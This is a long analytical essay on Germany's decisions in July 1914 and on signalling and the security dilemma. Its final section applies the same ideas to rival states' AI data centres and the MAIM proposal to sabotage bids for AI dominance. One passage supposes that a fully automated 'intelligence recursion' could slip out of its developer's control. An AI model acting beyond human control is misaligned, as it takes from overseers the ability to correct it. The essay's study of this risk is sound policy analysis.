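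Trumpener cautiously concludes in *War Premeditated?* that the intelligence reports make the two generals' "clamor" for countermeasures "perhaps a bit more understandable". The reports help to explain why the generals asked for action but not why the government agreed to it. Schuker and Trachtenberg both hold that civilians kept the final decision in Germany, and the refusal of 29 July supports them. If the reports helped to cause the war, they did so by changing Bethmann Hollweg's mind.

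### The night of 29 to 30 July

On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and decided there was no longer any reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and stop there. Bethmann Hollweg passed the idea to Vienna that night, but he told his ambassador to avoid any impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria-Hungary back. He also wrote that if a world war proved unavoidable, Germany should fight it under the best possible conditions. Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams to Vienna are in the collection of German documents that Karl Kautsky compiled after the war.

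A little over a day later his tone had changed. At 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution, and wrote that Germany would not let Vienna drag it into a world war "wantonly and without regard to our advice".

Trachtenberg argues that Bethmann Hollweg gave up on confining the war to Austria-Hungary and Serbia only when he learned on 29 July of Russia's partial mobilization, because he then realized that Russia was not bluffing. The other possible cause of his change is Grey's warning that same day to the German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain would probably intervene if a continental war broke out. Rauchensteiner describes this warning as a shock to Bethmann Hollweg and thinks it destroyed the main assumption on which Germany and Austria-Hungary had risked war.

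The arrival times do not settle whether the Russian measures changed German decisions. Russia's notice of the partial mobilization and Lichnowsky's report from London both reached Berlin on the evening of 29 July, probably in that order and no more than a few hours apart, so Bethmann Hollweg had both before he sent the 3 a.m. telegram. The Russian news could have started the change, but he used his strongest language only after he had heard from London as well.

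Shortly before 3 a.m. on 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg sent Vienna Lichnowsky's account of Grey's warning. He added that if Austria-Hungary refused all mediation, Britain would side against the two allies, and Italy and Romania would probably not help them. This is good evidence that the warning worried him, although he may simply have chosen the argument most likely to impress Vienna, which already knew that Russia was mobilizing. A second telegram, sent at 3 a.m., was mainly about Vienna's refusal to hold talks with St Petersburg, so Russia concerned him too.

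Grey had also told Lichnowsky that if the powers accepted mediation, he could obtain every possible satisfaction for Austria-Hungary, and that Serbia would be punished with Russia's consent. Like the news of Russian mobilization, the message from London made war more likely, but it also gave Bethmann Hollweg a proposal he could ask Vienna to accept.

One document Trachtenberg cites counts against his argument. On 30 July another Bavarian diplomat reported that the chancellor was still not sure whether the Russian and French measures were a "simple bluff". If that was his view on the day of the report, the partial mobilization had not fully convinced him that Russia was serious. Grey's warning therefore probably explains more of the change. But the Russian mobilization made the warning urgent, because Britain was threatening to join a war that would begin only if Russia or Germany acted.

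### Why the pressure on Vienna stopped

Bethmann Hollweg pressed Vienna for most of 30 July, and that evening he sent another telegram urging it to accept mediation. Later that night he told his ambassador not to act on it. In a draft explaining this reversal, he wrote that the General Staff had just informed him of military preparations by Germany's neighbours, especially in the east, and that these required a quick decision.

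This draft is the most direct evidence that reports about Russia changed a German decision. Bethmann Hollweg wrote it before Berlin had confirmed the general mobilization, but he never sent it. The explanation he sent to Vienna instead cited a message from the British king, George V. Bethmann Hollweg may have dropped the first version because it showed how much the generals were influencing him, or because it was not quite his reason. Either way, he withdrew the pressure on Vienna and did not renew it in the same form.

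That morning Moltke had still been telling the Austro-Hungarians that Russia's partial mobilization gave Germany no cause to mobilize. By the afternoon he was urging them to mobilize against Russia immediately and promising that Germany would follow. Count Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, was receiving the opposite advice from the German chancellor and asked who was in charge in Berlin. He needed little persuading to mobilize, since he had already wanted both allies to answer Russia's partial mobilization with a full one.

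Moltke changed his position on the day the General Staff was most worried about Russian cavalry near the East Prussian border. The timing suggests that the reports influenced him, and that Russia's measures short of general mobilization were enough to move the chief of the General Staff from waiting to urging action. The Tsar had only just agreed to the general order, and nobody in Berlin could have known of it. Schuker would answer that Moltke had argued for a war with Russia since 1912, never changed his mind, and used the cavalry reports as an argument for something he already wanted. But a view he had held since 1912 doesn't explain why he was cautious on the morning of 30 July and not that afternoon.

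### The state of imminent danger of war

On the evening of 30 July Moltke and Falkenhayn again asked for a declaration of the state of imminent danger of war. This time Bethmann Hollweg agreed to a decision by noon the next day. Reliable confirmation of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin late on the morning of 31 July, and Germany made the declaration at 1 p.m.

The decision followed the Russian news by an hour or two, but the generals had obtained their deadline the night before. No one can know what Bethmann Hollweg would have done at noon if the news had not come. He had resisted for two days, and he still wanted Russia to take the blame. But he had just stopped pressing Vienna, so he no longer had a diplomatic reason to hold out for long.

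How much Russia's earlier measures mattered depends partly on whether the chancellor would have given in at noon without Russia's general mobilization, a question that remains unanswered. If he would have, the Period Preparatory to War and the partial mobilization had already largely brought about his decision, and the general mobilization only gave him a better justification. If he would have refused again, the general mobilization was decisive, and without it negotiations might have had another day or two.

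Grey made his most promising offer on 31 July. If Germany produced a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, he would tell the two countries that Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. Albertini praised this as skilful diplomacy but thought Grey should have made the offer six or seven days earlier. By the time he made it, Berlin had learned of the Russian general mobilization.

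### Why Bethmann Hollweg wanted Russia to move first

Bethmann Hollweg wanted Russia to look like the aggressor because of the effect on Austria-Hungary, as well as on the Social Democrats and Britain. On 8 July he told Riezler that Germany had a prospect of winning if war came from the east, so that Germany was fighting for Austria-Hungary and not the other way round. In other words, he doubted that his ally would fight hard in a war that looked like Germany's.

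In February 1913, more than a year before the crisis, Moltke wrote to Conrad that a European war would have to come sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs". Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary at the time.

Moltke argued that Germany's military position worsened each day it waited for Russia to act first. Bethmann Hollweg still chose to wait on 29 July and again on 30 July. He evidently cared more about support at home and abroad than about a few days of preparation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of a Russian head start controlled German policy. Schuker uses a term from nuclear strategy to call this a "second-strike strategy", in which acting first mattered little.

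But a government can want its opponent to look like the aggressor without wanting war. Notes of a French cabinet meeting on 30 July record the same reasoning, that for the sake of public opinion the Germans should put themselves in the wrong. Trachtenberg considers this normal for any government that believes war is close. Bethmann Hollweg's concern about appearances is therefore evidence that he expected war, but only weak evidence that he wanted it.

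### Whether the order of mobilizations mattered

Copeland and Schuker regard the dispute over who mobilized first as largely a distraction, because they think Germany had already chosen war or accepted it. Copeland's evidence includes a remark by a German foreign ministry official on 31 July that the government's only fear was that Russia would back down at the last moment and accept the ultimatum. Buchanan, the British ambassador in St Petersburg, heard of the remark from a neutral country's representative and published it in his memoirs in 1923. The story fits Moltke's outburst of 1 August, but it is too indirect to be strong evidence by itself.

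The 3 a.m. telegram is the hardest document for Copeland to explain. He ranks a continental war as Germany's first choice, and by the night of 29 July Germany was close to getting one, with Russia mobilizing first. Yet in the telegram the German chancellor demanded that Austria-Hungary negotiate.

Copeland's argument is easier to defend if Grey's warning, rather than Russia's partial mobilization, caused Bethmann Hollweg's telegram to Vienna. Copeland ranks a continental war as Germany's preferred outcome and leaves Britain out for simplicity, but a war that included Britain was worse for Germany. The warning may therefore have made Bethmann Hollweg recoil from the larger war while he still wanted the smaller one. If the partial mobilization caused the telegram, it is hard to reconcile with Copeland's argument that Germany had been waiting for Russia to mobilize. His supporters could also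 argue that Bethmann Hollweg wanted a record of having tried for peace, but the telegram was secret and unusually harsh towards an ally he could not risk losing.

Schuker's position is easier to reconcile with the documents, because he claims only that Bethmann Hollweg deliberately ran the risk of war. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) also calls the chancellor's policy a calculated risk. In a letter of 22 August 1914, which Schuker cites, Riezler wrote that the war was not exactly intended but that his superiors had taken it into account, and that it had broken out "at the most favorable moment". Raymond Poincaré, who had every reason to look for a German plot, read Kautsky's documents in the 1920s and found no methodical plan, only "a crazy chaos" of foolishness, deceit and inconsistency. He put most of the blame on Vienna. But a government that runs a risk can still change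 course as the risk grows, so even on Schuker's reading, Russia's measures could have mattered more than he allows.

Trachtenberg calls military preparations a "two-edged sword" because they could push Germany towards a settlement or towards immediate war, and he thinks Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, felt both pressures on the night of 29 to 30 July. The telegrams to Vienna are evidence of the pressure to bargain, though Grey's warning may account for much of it. Moltke's closing paragraph, his messages to Vienna on 30 July and Bethmann Hollweg's unsent draft are evidence of the pressure to fight. This mixture is hard to reconcile with Copeland's ranking, since a government with a settled preference for war would have had no reason to waver.

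### Pre-emptive or preventive war

The documents also help to show what kind of war German leaders thought they were choosing. Pre-emptive action means striking or mobilizing first because an attack seems imminent, while a preventive war is one a government chooses now because it expects the balance of power to worsen. There is strong evidence of preventive thinking from before the crisis peaked. On the Cambridge Blog, Jack Levy calls the growth of Russian military power the most fundamental structural change in Europe in the decade before the war. On 6 July, Riezler recorded the chancellor's view that the future belonged to Russia, which weighed on Germany like a nightmare. In 1918 Bethmann Hollweg admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and said the soldiers had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

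He made the admission after nearly four years of war, when he may have wanted to share responsibility with the army. Still, it damaged his own case, and it matches what he said in July 1914. Thomas Otte, however, argues that Bethmann Hollweg gave no thought to a preventive war and wanted only to keep the conflict local, and Hew Strachan thinks Moltke's views on preventive war played no part in July 1914.

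Moltke's memorandum gives Strachan some support. Moltke wrote about the days Germany was losing to Russian preparations and did not mention the strength Russia would have in 1916 or 1917, which is closer to an argument for pre-emptive action. But he was writing an official paper to persuade a chancellor who already knew the long-term case, and that spring he had told Jagow that in two or three years Germany's enemies would be so strong that he would not know how to deal with them. The omission does not show that he had given up the long-term argument.

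The Russian measures were essential to Germany's decision if the war was pre-emptive, but if it was purely preventive, Germany could in principle have chosen it without them. Trachtenberg's account combines the two explanations, because military preparations that take days can convince a government that an enemy will still be hostile years later, when it will be stronger. Moltke did not state this reasoning explicitly in his memorandum, nor did Bethmann Hollweg in his telegrams to Vienna, so historians have to infer it from fears that both men had expressed earlier. The inference is plausible for Moltke, who needed little convincing that Russia was hostile. It is less certain for Bethmann Hollweg, who on 30 July was apparently still unsure of Russia's intentions.

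## Why preparations are hard to tell from an attack

On 30 July Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg had access to much the same reports about Russia, but only Moltke wanted to act at once. Most of the acts reported were ambiguous signals, meaning that an observer would expect them both from a state preparing to attack and from one taking precautions. Political scientists have often used July 1914 to study when a government can tell these two cases apart, and why it might act before it knows which one it faces.

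### Cheap words and costly acts

Robert Jervis, who introduced the 2017 forum on the origins of the war, separated signals from indices in his first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to CESRAN's *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis*, the idea behind the book was "why should we believe anything?" Jervis used "signal" narrowly, to mean a statement or gesture that a dishonest government can make as easily as an honest one. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a survey of his work, describes indices as behaviour too burdensome, or too integral to the actor, to be empty talk of this kind.

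On 26 July, Sukhomlinov gave his word of honour that Russia had not ordered mobilization. This was a signal, and although such an assurance is easy to give, it was true. The next day, some frontier guards withdrew prematurely, which looked like an index, or behaviour that reveals a decision. An index is reliable only if the behaviour results from the decision it seems to reveal, and this one was misleading because a few local officers had acted by mistake.

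Governments in a crisis have a reason to lie about how far they will go. As *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains, a person cannot credibly reveal private information when others know that she has an incentive to bluff. The usual solution is a costly signal, an action that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, James Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. A government can sink costs by spending money in advance that it will not get back, and his examples include mobilizing troops. Or it can tie its hands by committing itself so publicly that its own people would punish it for backing down. In his game models, leaders who send either signal never bluff.

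The Period Preparatory to War was expensive enough to count as a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, but it was secret, so the expense could persuade only those who knew about it. Because of the secrecy, it also did not tie the government's hands, since the public had heard no promise that the Tsar could break. The partial mobilization, which Russia announced, came much closer to the signals Fearon describes.

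Even an announced measure could carry only part of the message that Russia needed to send. Fearon's signals show resolve, the willingness to fight if challenged. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) provides some evidence that they work. In its survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, both kinds of signal affected judgements of a leader's resolve. Russia wanted Austria-Hungary to believe that it would fight, but it also wanted Germany to believe that it would not attack. The expense of mobilizing could not reassure Germany, because a government planning an attack would willingly accept the same expense.

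To reassure Germany, Russia would have needed to do something that an attacker could not do without undermining its own plans. Letting the German attaché inspect the garrisons facing Germany, while leaving the reservists there at home, would have been evidence of restraint. It would also have left Russia vulnerable if Germany was the one planning to attack.

### Defences that threaten a neighbour

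That last difficulty is an instance of the security dilemma. According to CESRAN, John Herz introduced the term in 1950. Jervis gave the best-known definition in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978): many of the means by which a state makes itself more secure make other states less secure. For example, a state that moves troops to its border may alarm a neighbour that has no hostile plans.

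Jervis explained the danger with Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their places, and each would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit. But if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who merely suspects that another will run has a reason to run first. In July 1914, on the most charitable view of both governments, Germany and Russia each preferred that neither mobilize, and each thought the worst outcome was to be unready while the other was ready.

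The Russian cavalry at Mława, near East Prussia, was there to screen the frontier, but the same force could also raid across it, which worried the German General Staff.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is mild when a state's defensive weapons look different from its offensive ones, and when defenders have the advantage over attackers. Cavalry looked the same whether it was meant for defence or attack. The mines that Russia laid off Dünamünde were clearly defensive, since no one can invade a country with a minefield. Berlin could infer from them that Russia thought a war with Germany possible, but they did not threaten Germany if it stayed away. Navies in general behaved more calmly than armies in 1914. Jervis points out that everyone knew submarines, mines and coastal guns favoured the defender at sea, so each fleet at first prepared to defend itself.

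A government that doesn't understand the security dilemma takes its own harmlessness for granted, so it will treat the other side's alarm as proof of bad intentions. Jervis's example is Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who told senators in 1949 that the North Atlantic treaty could worry only an aggressor. Sazonov came close to this mistake on 29 July, when he took Germany's warning about the Russian preparations as a sign that war was probably inevitable.

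Jervis did not think that more understanding would always help. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of their beliefs about the causes of the First World War, treated Hitler as having limited grievances that they could satisfy. A government that is too ready to assume its neighbour is arming out of fear will give an aggressor time.

### Why waiting seemed dangerous

Ambiguity would have mattered less if both sides could have waited for better evidence. Thomas Schelling explained why they thought they could not in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints long passages from the book. He thought the worst confrontation was one in which each side believes it will win if it is quick and lose if it is slow. In 1914 a country prepared for war by taking the same steps it would take to start one, so each side's preparations frightened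 the other into preparing faster, a process Schelling called mutual alarm.

Schelling used Russia's partial mobilization to illustrate a choice between provoking Germany and being open to a German attack. He made the dilemma too neat, since Bethmann Hollweg objected even to the partial mobilization and Russia did convert it into a full one. But he was right that a preparation can force a decision if it leaves an army less ready later than it would have been without it. He compared it to bombers that take off on a warning. They cannot circle indefinitely, and if they are recalled they land short of fuel, with tired crews, less ready than before. The Russian staff objected to a partial mobilization for the same kind of reason.

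Schelling's remedy was for both sides to build forces that could survive a first strike, so that each could follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." He also thought danger had some use because it makes people careful, as when they sit more carefully in a canoe than in a rowing boat. Trachtenberg's account of July 1914 builds on the same idea.

Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that a government's advantage from moving first depends on how secretly it can move, how far the secret move would change the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, there is no advantage. Russia's general mobilization of 30 July was not very secret, although Sazonov wanted to begin it without a public announcement to avoid worsening relations with Germany. According to a Russian historian's account, which Luigi Albertini repeated at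 third hand, the German ambassador astonished officials at the Russian foreign ministry the next morning by arriving with one of the red call-up posters. Van Evera estimates that in July 1914 rivals usually noticed signs of secret mobilization within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, and that the most anyone could gain was two to four days.

European leaders thought that even a few days' lead mattered a great deal. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day of delay. Moltke told the Austrians on 30 July that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Van Evera blames an exaggerated faith in the attack, since leaders who expected defenders to hold would have cared less about such a lead. He cautiously concludes that the war as a whole was pre-emptive "in some modest measure".

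### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation can separate how likely an attack seems from how harmful waiting would be, which are confused in these theories. All the numbers are invented and are not estimates of what anyone in Berlin believed.

Suppose that a German officer begins by thinking there is a 0.20 chance that Russia is preparing to attack and a 0.80 chance that it is only taking precautions. He then learns that Russia has posted guards on its railway bridges. He would expect to see this with probability 0.95 before an attack, and with probability 0.80 if Russia were being careful. Bayes's rule, the standard method of revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives his new belief:

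(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.83 = 0.23

In 1,000 such crises, 200 would lead to an attack and 800 would not. Guards would appear on the bridges in 190 of the 200 and 640 of the 800. An attack would therefore follow in 190 of the 830 crises with guards, or about 23 percent, compared with 20 percent of all crises. The officer learns almost nothing from the guards, because nearly every frightened government would post them.

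Next he discovers that Russia has been hiding the measure. If an attacker would hide it with probability 0.90 and a careful government with probability 0.50, his belief that Russia is planning an attack rises to 0.35. A general call-up of reservists in the districts facing Germany would be far more informative. If the probability of a call-up is 0.95 before an attack but only 0.10 as a precaution, the call-up alone would raise his original estimate from 0.20 to 0.70.

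| What the officer knows | Crises that end in an attack | Crises that do not | Belief in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 0.20 |
| Russia has taken a common readiness measure | 190 | 640 | 0.23 |
| Russia has taken the measure and hidden it | 171 | 320 | 0.35 |
| Russia has called up reservists facing Germany (taken alone) | 190 | 80 | 0.70 |

An act is stronger evidence of a planned attack when a government planning one is much more likely to take it than a careful government is. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.2, for the railway guards and 9.5 for the call-up. An observer therefore learns most from acts that a careful government would seldom choose, however warlike other acts look.

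### How delay can decide

The officer must choose between acting and waiting. Let C be the loss from acting when no attack was coming, and L the loss from waiting when one was. If he thinks the probability of an attack is p, waiting has an expected loss of p × L, and acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Acting is better when p is greater than C ÷ (C + L). L corresponds to what Jervis called the cost of being exploited. He argued that a state for which this cost is low can let the other side move first and "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace".

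Set C at 3. The table gives the threshold for three values of L, and what the officer should do after each discovery.

| Cost of waiting wrongly (L) | Threshold | Common measure (0.23) | Hidden measure (0.35) | Call-up (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | Wait | Wait | Act |
| 6 | 0.33 | Wait | Act | Act |
| 12 | 0.20 | Act | Act | Act |

When L is 12, seeing some guards on a bridge is enough to make the officer act. He is hardly more convinced that Russia will attack than he was at the start, and he still thinks it more than three times as likely that it will not. He acts because wrongly holding back would do so much harm. Moltke argued similarly in his memorandum of 29 July, dwelling on lost time without estimating how likely Russia was to attack if Germany held back.

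The days Germany had already lost were not in themselves a reason to hurry, because it could not recover them. L rises only if another day of waiting would do more harm than the last one did, perhaps because Russian corps would soon be strong enough to overrun the small German force in East Prussia. Moltke did not show that Germany was near such a point.

The value of C matters as much. Germany's mobilization plan began with an attack on Liège, so a needless German mobilization meant a needless war with France and Russia, and probably with Britain. If C were 30 and L were 12, the threshold would be 0.71, and even the call-up would not quite justify mobilizing. Bethmann Hollweg did not know about the Liège attack and so may have set C too low.

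### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that Russia was either planning an attack or taking a precaution. Russia's real position was between the two, since it was preparing to fight Germany if Germany defended Austria-Hungary. The calculation also assumes that the officer's evidence is accurate, but Berlin repeatedly received reports that the Warsaw district was mobilizing before it was. Suppose the probability of a reported call-up is 0.95 if one has happened and 0.30 if none has. A report would then raise the officer's belief in an attack from 0.20 to only 0.39, whereas knowing for certain of a call-up would have raised it to 0.70.

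Multiplying the probabilities also requires the observations to be independent, meaning that if the officer already knew whether an attack was coming, one observation would not help him predict another. In July 1914 they were not independent, because a single regulation ordered the railway guards, the mines, the cover troops and the secrecy. If he treated ten such measures as separate pieces of evidence, each with the weak ratio of the railway guards, his probability of an attack would rise from 0.20 to 0.58. If he knew that they all followed from one order, it would stay near 0.23. The secrecy would also add nothing if the regulation required it whatever the Russian government planned. That is some reason to think that the concealment misled Berlin, although historians still dispute what the concealment shows about Russian motives.

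The example's worst fault is probably that it ignores timing. On the same invented numbers, an officer who looked for a call-up facing Germany and found none should lower his belief to about 0.01. German officers were in that position on 29 July, but the call-up could still come the next day, and it did. Its absence on the 29th was good evidence of what Russia had done so far, but much weaker evidence of what it would do.

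The calculation also leaves out Russia's reactions. It treats the chance of an attack as a fixed fact for the officer to discover, but the chance of war with Russia in 1914 depended partly on what Germany did. This feedback is central to both Jervis's and Schelling's arguments, and ignoring it makes acting look safer than it was.

### The objection about German aims

Copeland would say that this analysis misses the point because Germany's estimate of the odds did not cause the war. If Germany's leaders preferred a continental war to any settlement, they would have lost little by fighting a needless one. C and the threshold would then both be close to zero, and Germany would have attacked whether or not Russia took any military measures. The Stag Hunt would not describe the crisis either, because in that game both players most want to cooperate, and Germany would have preferred war.

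The calculation cannot refute Copeland's argument. A frightened government with a large L and an aggressive one with a small C may act on the same day after reading the same reports, so the decision to act does not show which kind of government made it. Waiting is slightly better evidence, since a state that wanted war had less reason to hold back, but Bethmann Hollweg also waited so that Russia would appear to be the aggressor. Evidence for or against Copeland has to come from what German leaders wrote and said.

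Jervis doubted that the two kinds of government were so distinct. In 1978 he called the question whether Germany wanted world power or only to defend a weakening ally "misleading" to some extent. Its leaders believed that attack had the advantage, he argued, so war looked like the best way both to expand and to avoid a serious loss. In terms of the threshold, fear that Russia was about to get ahead raises L, which is pre-emptive reasoning. Fear that war would come anyway in 1916 or 1917, on worse terms, lowers C, because a war fought too early no longer seems much of a loss, which is preventive reasoning. Both fears lower the threshold, so a government that feels both will need very little evidence. Expansionist aims and fears can therefore exist together, but this doesn't show how much of each there was in Berlin.

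In the forum he published with colleagues, Jervis recalls that when he teaches the Prisoner's Dilemma, a related puzzle, a student occasionally asks who put the people in this situation. The same question applies to L, which the officer in the example takes as given. Germany's generals had themselves made delay so dangerous by the war plan they chose.

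## AI computing projects as ambiguous preparations

In July 1914 German leaders could see Russian trains and trenches but had to guess what they were for. Governments face a similar difficulty with a rival's AI industry. The most capable AI systems need data centres, which are large sites full of specialized computer chips. Other governments can watch these sites go up, but it is much harder for them to learn whether the owner means to sell services to the public or to build a system that would let one country dominate the others. A government that assumed the worst might mistake ordinary commercial growth for an imminent attempt to gain a decisive advantage, and try to stop it by force.

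Writers on this danger usually take their historical examples from the Cold War. The Substack blogger robertsdavidn, trying to explain why AI could be humanity's doom, instead uses the continental powers' war planners and their railway timetables. The parallel is more with planning for speed than with misreading a rival.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of misreading. It collects papers that RAND, an American research institute, and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most important tasks as well as people can. Sarah Kreps applies Jervis's security dilemma to AGI and thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before it arrives, when governments do not know how far their rivals have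 got. Her historical example is the early Cold War, with its crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

### The proposal to deter a bid for superintelligence

The best-known proposal for handling the danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They expect that a country with sole control of it could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might no longer be deterred by other countries' nuclear weapons.

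They argue that other states would not wait for that to happen, but would respond to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with sabotage. A rival could start with covert operations to spoil a training run, the long computation in which an AI system learns from data. It could then move to overt cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. If every major power knew that its rivals could do this, none would attempt such a bid. The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

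Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is closer to the situation of July 1914 than nuclear deterrence is, because a government would have to act on its judgement of what its rival was about to do. The motive would be preventive, but a shift in power that could happen within months would feel as urgent as an attack.

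Hendrycks and Khoja also say which projects would justify sabotage. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors, unlike present research, in which AI assists people. American and Chinese AI may be only months apart, but they think a country that fully automated its research could leap far ahead of the other. It might also lose control of what it had made, so even its allies would have reason to object.

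Under the proposal, states would recognize such a project through espionage and by monitoring computing power, chips and data centres in particular. The proposal also mentions the professional activities of AI developers' scientists. It calls for states to spare data centres that only run consumer services, and suggests that AI-assisted inspections could eventually help tell the two apart.

### What outsiders can see

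Hendrycks and Khoja write that data centres for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about a rival's computing capacity. Kreps points out that they learn much less about its progress, which lies in data, private code and closed computer systems. Analysts cannot count these as they would count missiles. The table compares what outsiders can learn about capacity and progress.

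| Subject | What outsiders can often learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Where they are and roughly how large | Whether they are training a new system or serving customers |
| Power supply | How much electricity a site can draw | What the computers are using it for |
| Chip purchases | Approximate numbers, if the sales are traceable | Where the chips will go and who will use them |
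| Research staff | Hiring, publications, or a sudden silence | Whether the silence protects a weapon or a trade secret |
| Training runs | Little without spies or inspectors | The purpose, the results, and how much of the research AI is doing |
| Algorithms | Little until the developer publishes or releases something | How much less computing the developer now needs |

Outsiders can see mostly computing capacity, and the same chips can answer customers' questions one month and train a new system the next. A German officer had a similar problem with the Moscow corps, which could fight on either front once it had mobilized.

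Judging an AI project by its physical capacity can also lead observers to underestimate it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 had needed far less money and infrastructure than comparable American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said they had been surprised.

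Arnold describes two errors that could follow. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington might then begin sabotage, and China might retaliate. Or American spies might miss a new model design until it was too late to respond. He thinks states should also track new algorithms, model designs, ways of learning from data, skilled people and energy. This would help with the second error, but it would also produce more ambiguous evidence that could lead to the first, since a commercial company would hire good researchers anyway.

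### Can a state see enough to deter?

*AI Frontiers* is a magazine that Hendrycks edits, and Arnold broadly welcomes the proposal. But Arnold thinks its logic fails if the two sides cannot observe each other reliably. Besides the poor evidence, he points to the number of places a government would have to watch. At least a dozen laboratories in the United States are developing advanced models, some at several sites. He expects China to find this easier because security at American companies is lax. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps foreign observers, but their laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate.

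*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has sufficient means to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike. A government with a doubtful report would then have to choose between war and doing nothing.

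Michael Mazarr of RAND raises a related objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restating an argument he had made earlier with two colleagues. Governments would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. Each side would search the other's AI work for signs of danger "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons, which makes the threat hard to believe.

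Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of this criticism applies to the race to superintelligence itself, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. If states cannot see what their rivals are doing and fear a sudden breakthrough, some will act early or by mistake. They believe their proposals would make this less likely, because states would agree on steps of escalation, discuss limits and check each other's projects.

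That is a fair reply to part of the criticism, since poor visibility would be dangerous even without MAIM. But a threat of sabotage can make visibility worse by giving states a new reason to hide their projects. Arnold thinks China might release false information to make itself look less advanced than it is. Such secrecy would make innocent explanations harder to believe, as Russia's did in 1914. For MAIM to work, states would have to stay open to rivals who were threatening to attack them.

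Analysts also read protective measures in opposite ways. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. If a rival did so anyway, and refused both transparency and negotiation after milder acts of sabotage, they would treat this as "ample confirmation" that it was belligerent. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that no one could gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. If Washington followed the RAND analysts and Beijing followed Hendrycks and Khoja, Beijing could take an American precaution as proof of aggression.

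Another dispute is whether a threat needs a precise threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja say it does not. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. If other messages fail, Hendrycks and Khoja add, a small act of sabotage can show that a rival has gone too far. Germany's shifting warnings in July 1914 are a less encouraging precedent. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that they want continuing talks to clarify the limits. But a rival might read a small act of sabotage as the start of a larger attack rather than as a message.

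### How long could a rival afford to wait?

A suspicious government need not act if it has time to learn more, but in Arnold's worst case it has no time. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. A state that feared this might decide that it would suffer less from retaliation for an attack than from permanent domination. Its rival could foresee that decision and consider striking first.

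Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Mazarr expects an even more gradual change, made up of many small steps and reaching some fields long before others. On this view, neither country would face a single moment at which it had to act or lose. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that a one-week lead would not make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capabilities.

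If AI took over research one task at a time, panic would be less likely, but a clear limit would be harder to set because governments could argue for years about whether people were still in charge.

How much a state would lose by waiting also depends on what superintelligence could do, which nobody knows because no such system exists to test. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon, whose theory of costly signals bears on Russia's mobilization, argues that AGI would not let a country safely conquer or easily coerce a rival with well-protected nuclear forces. If he is right, a nuclear power that fell behind could safely wait. Hendrycks and Khoja think that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, in which case waiting could be fatal.

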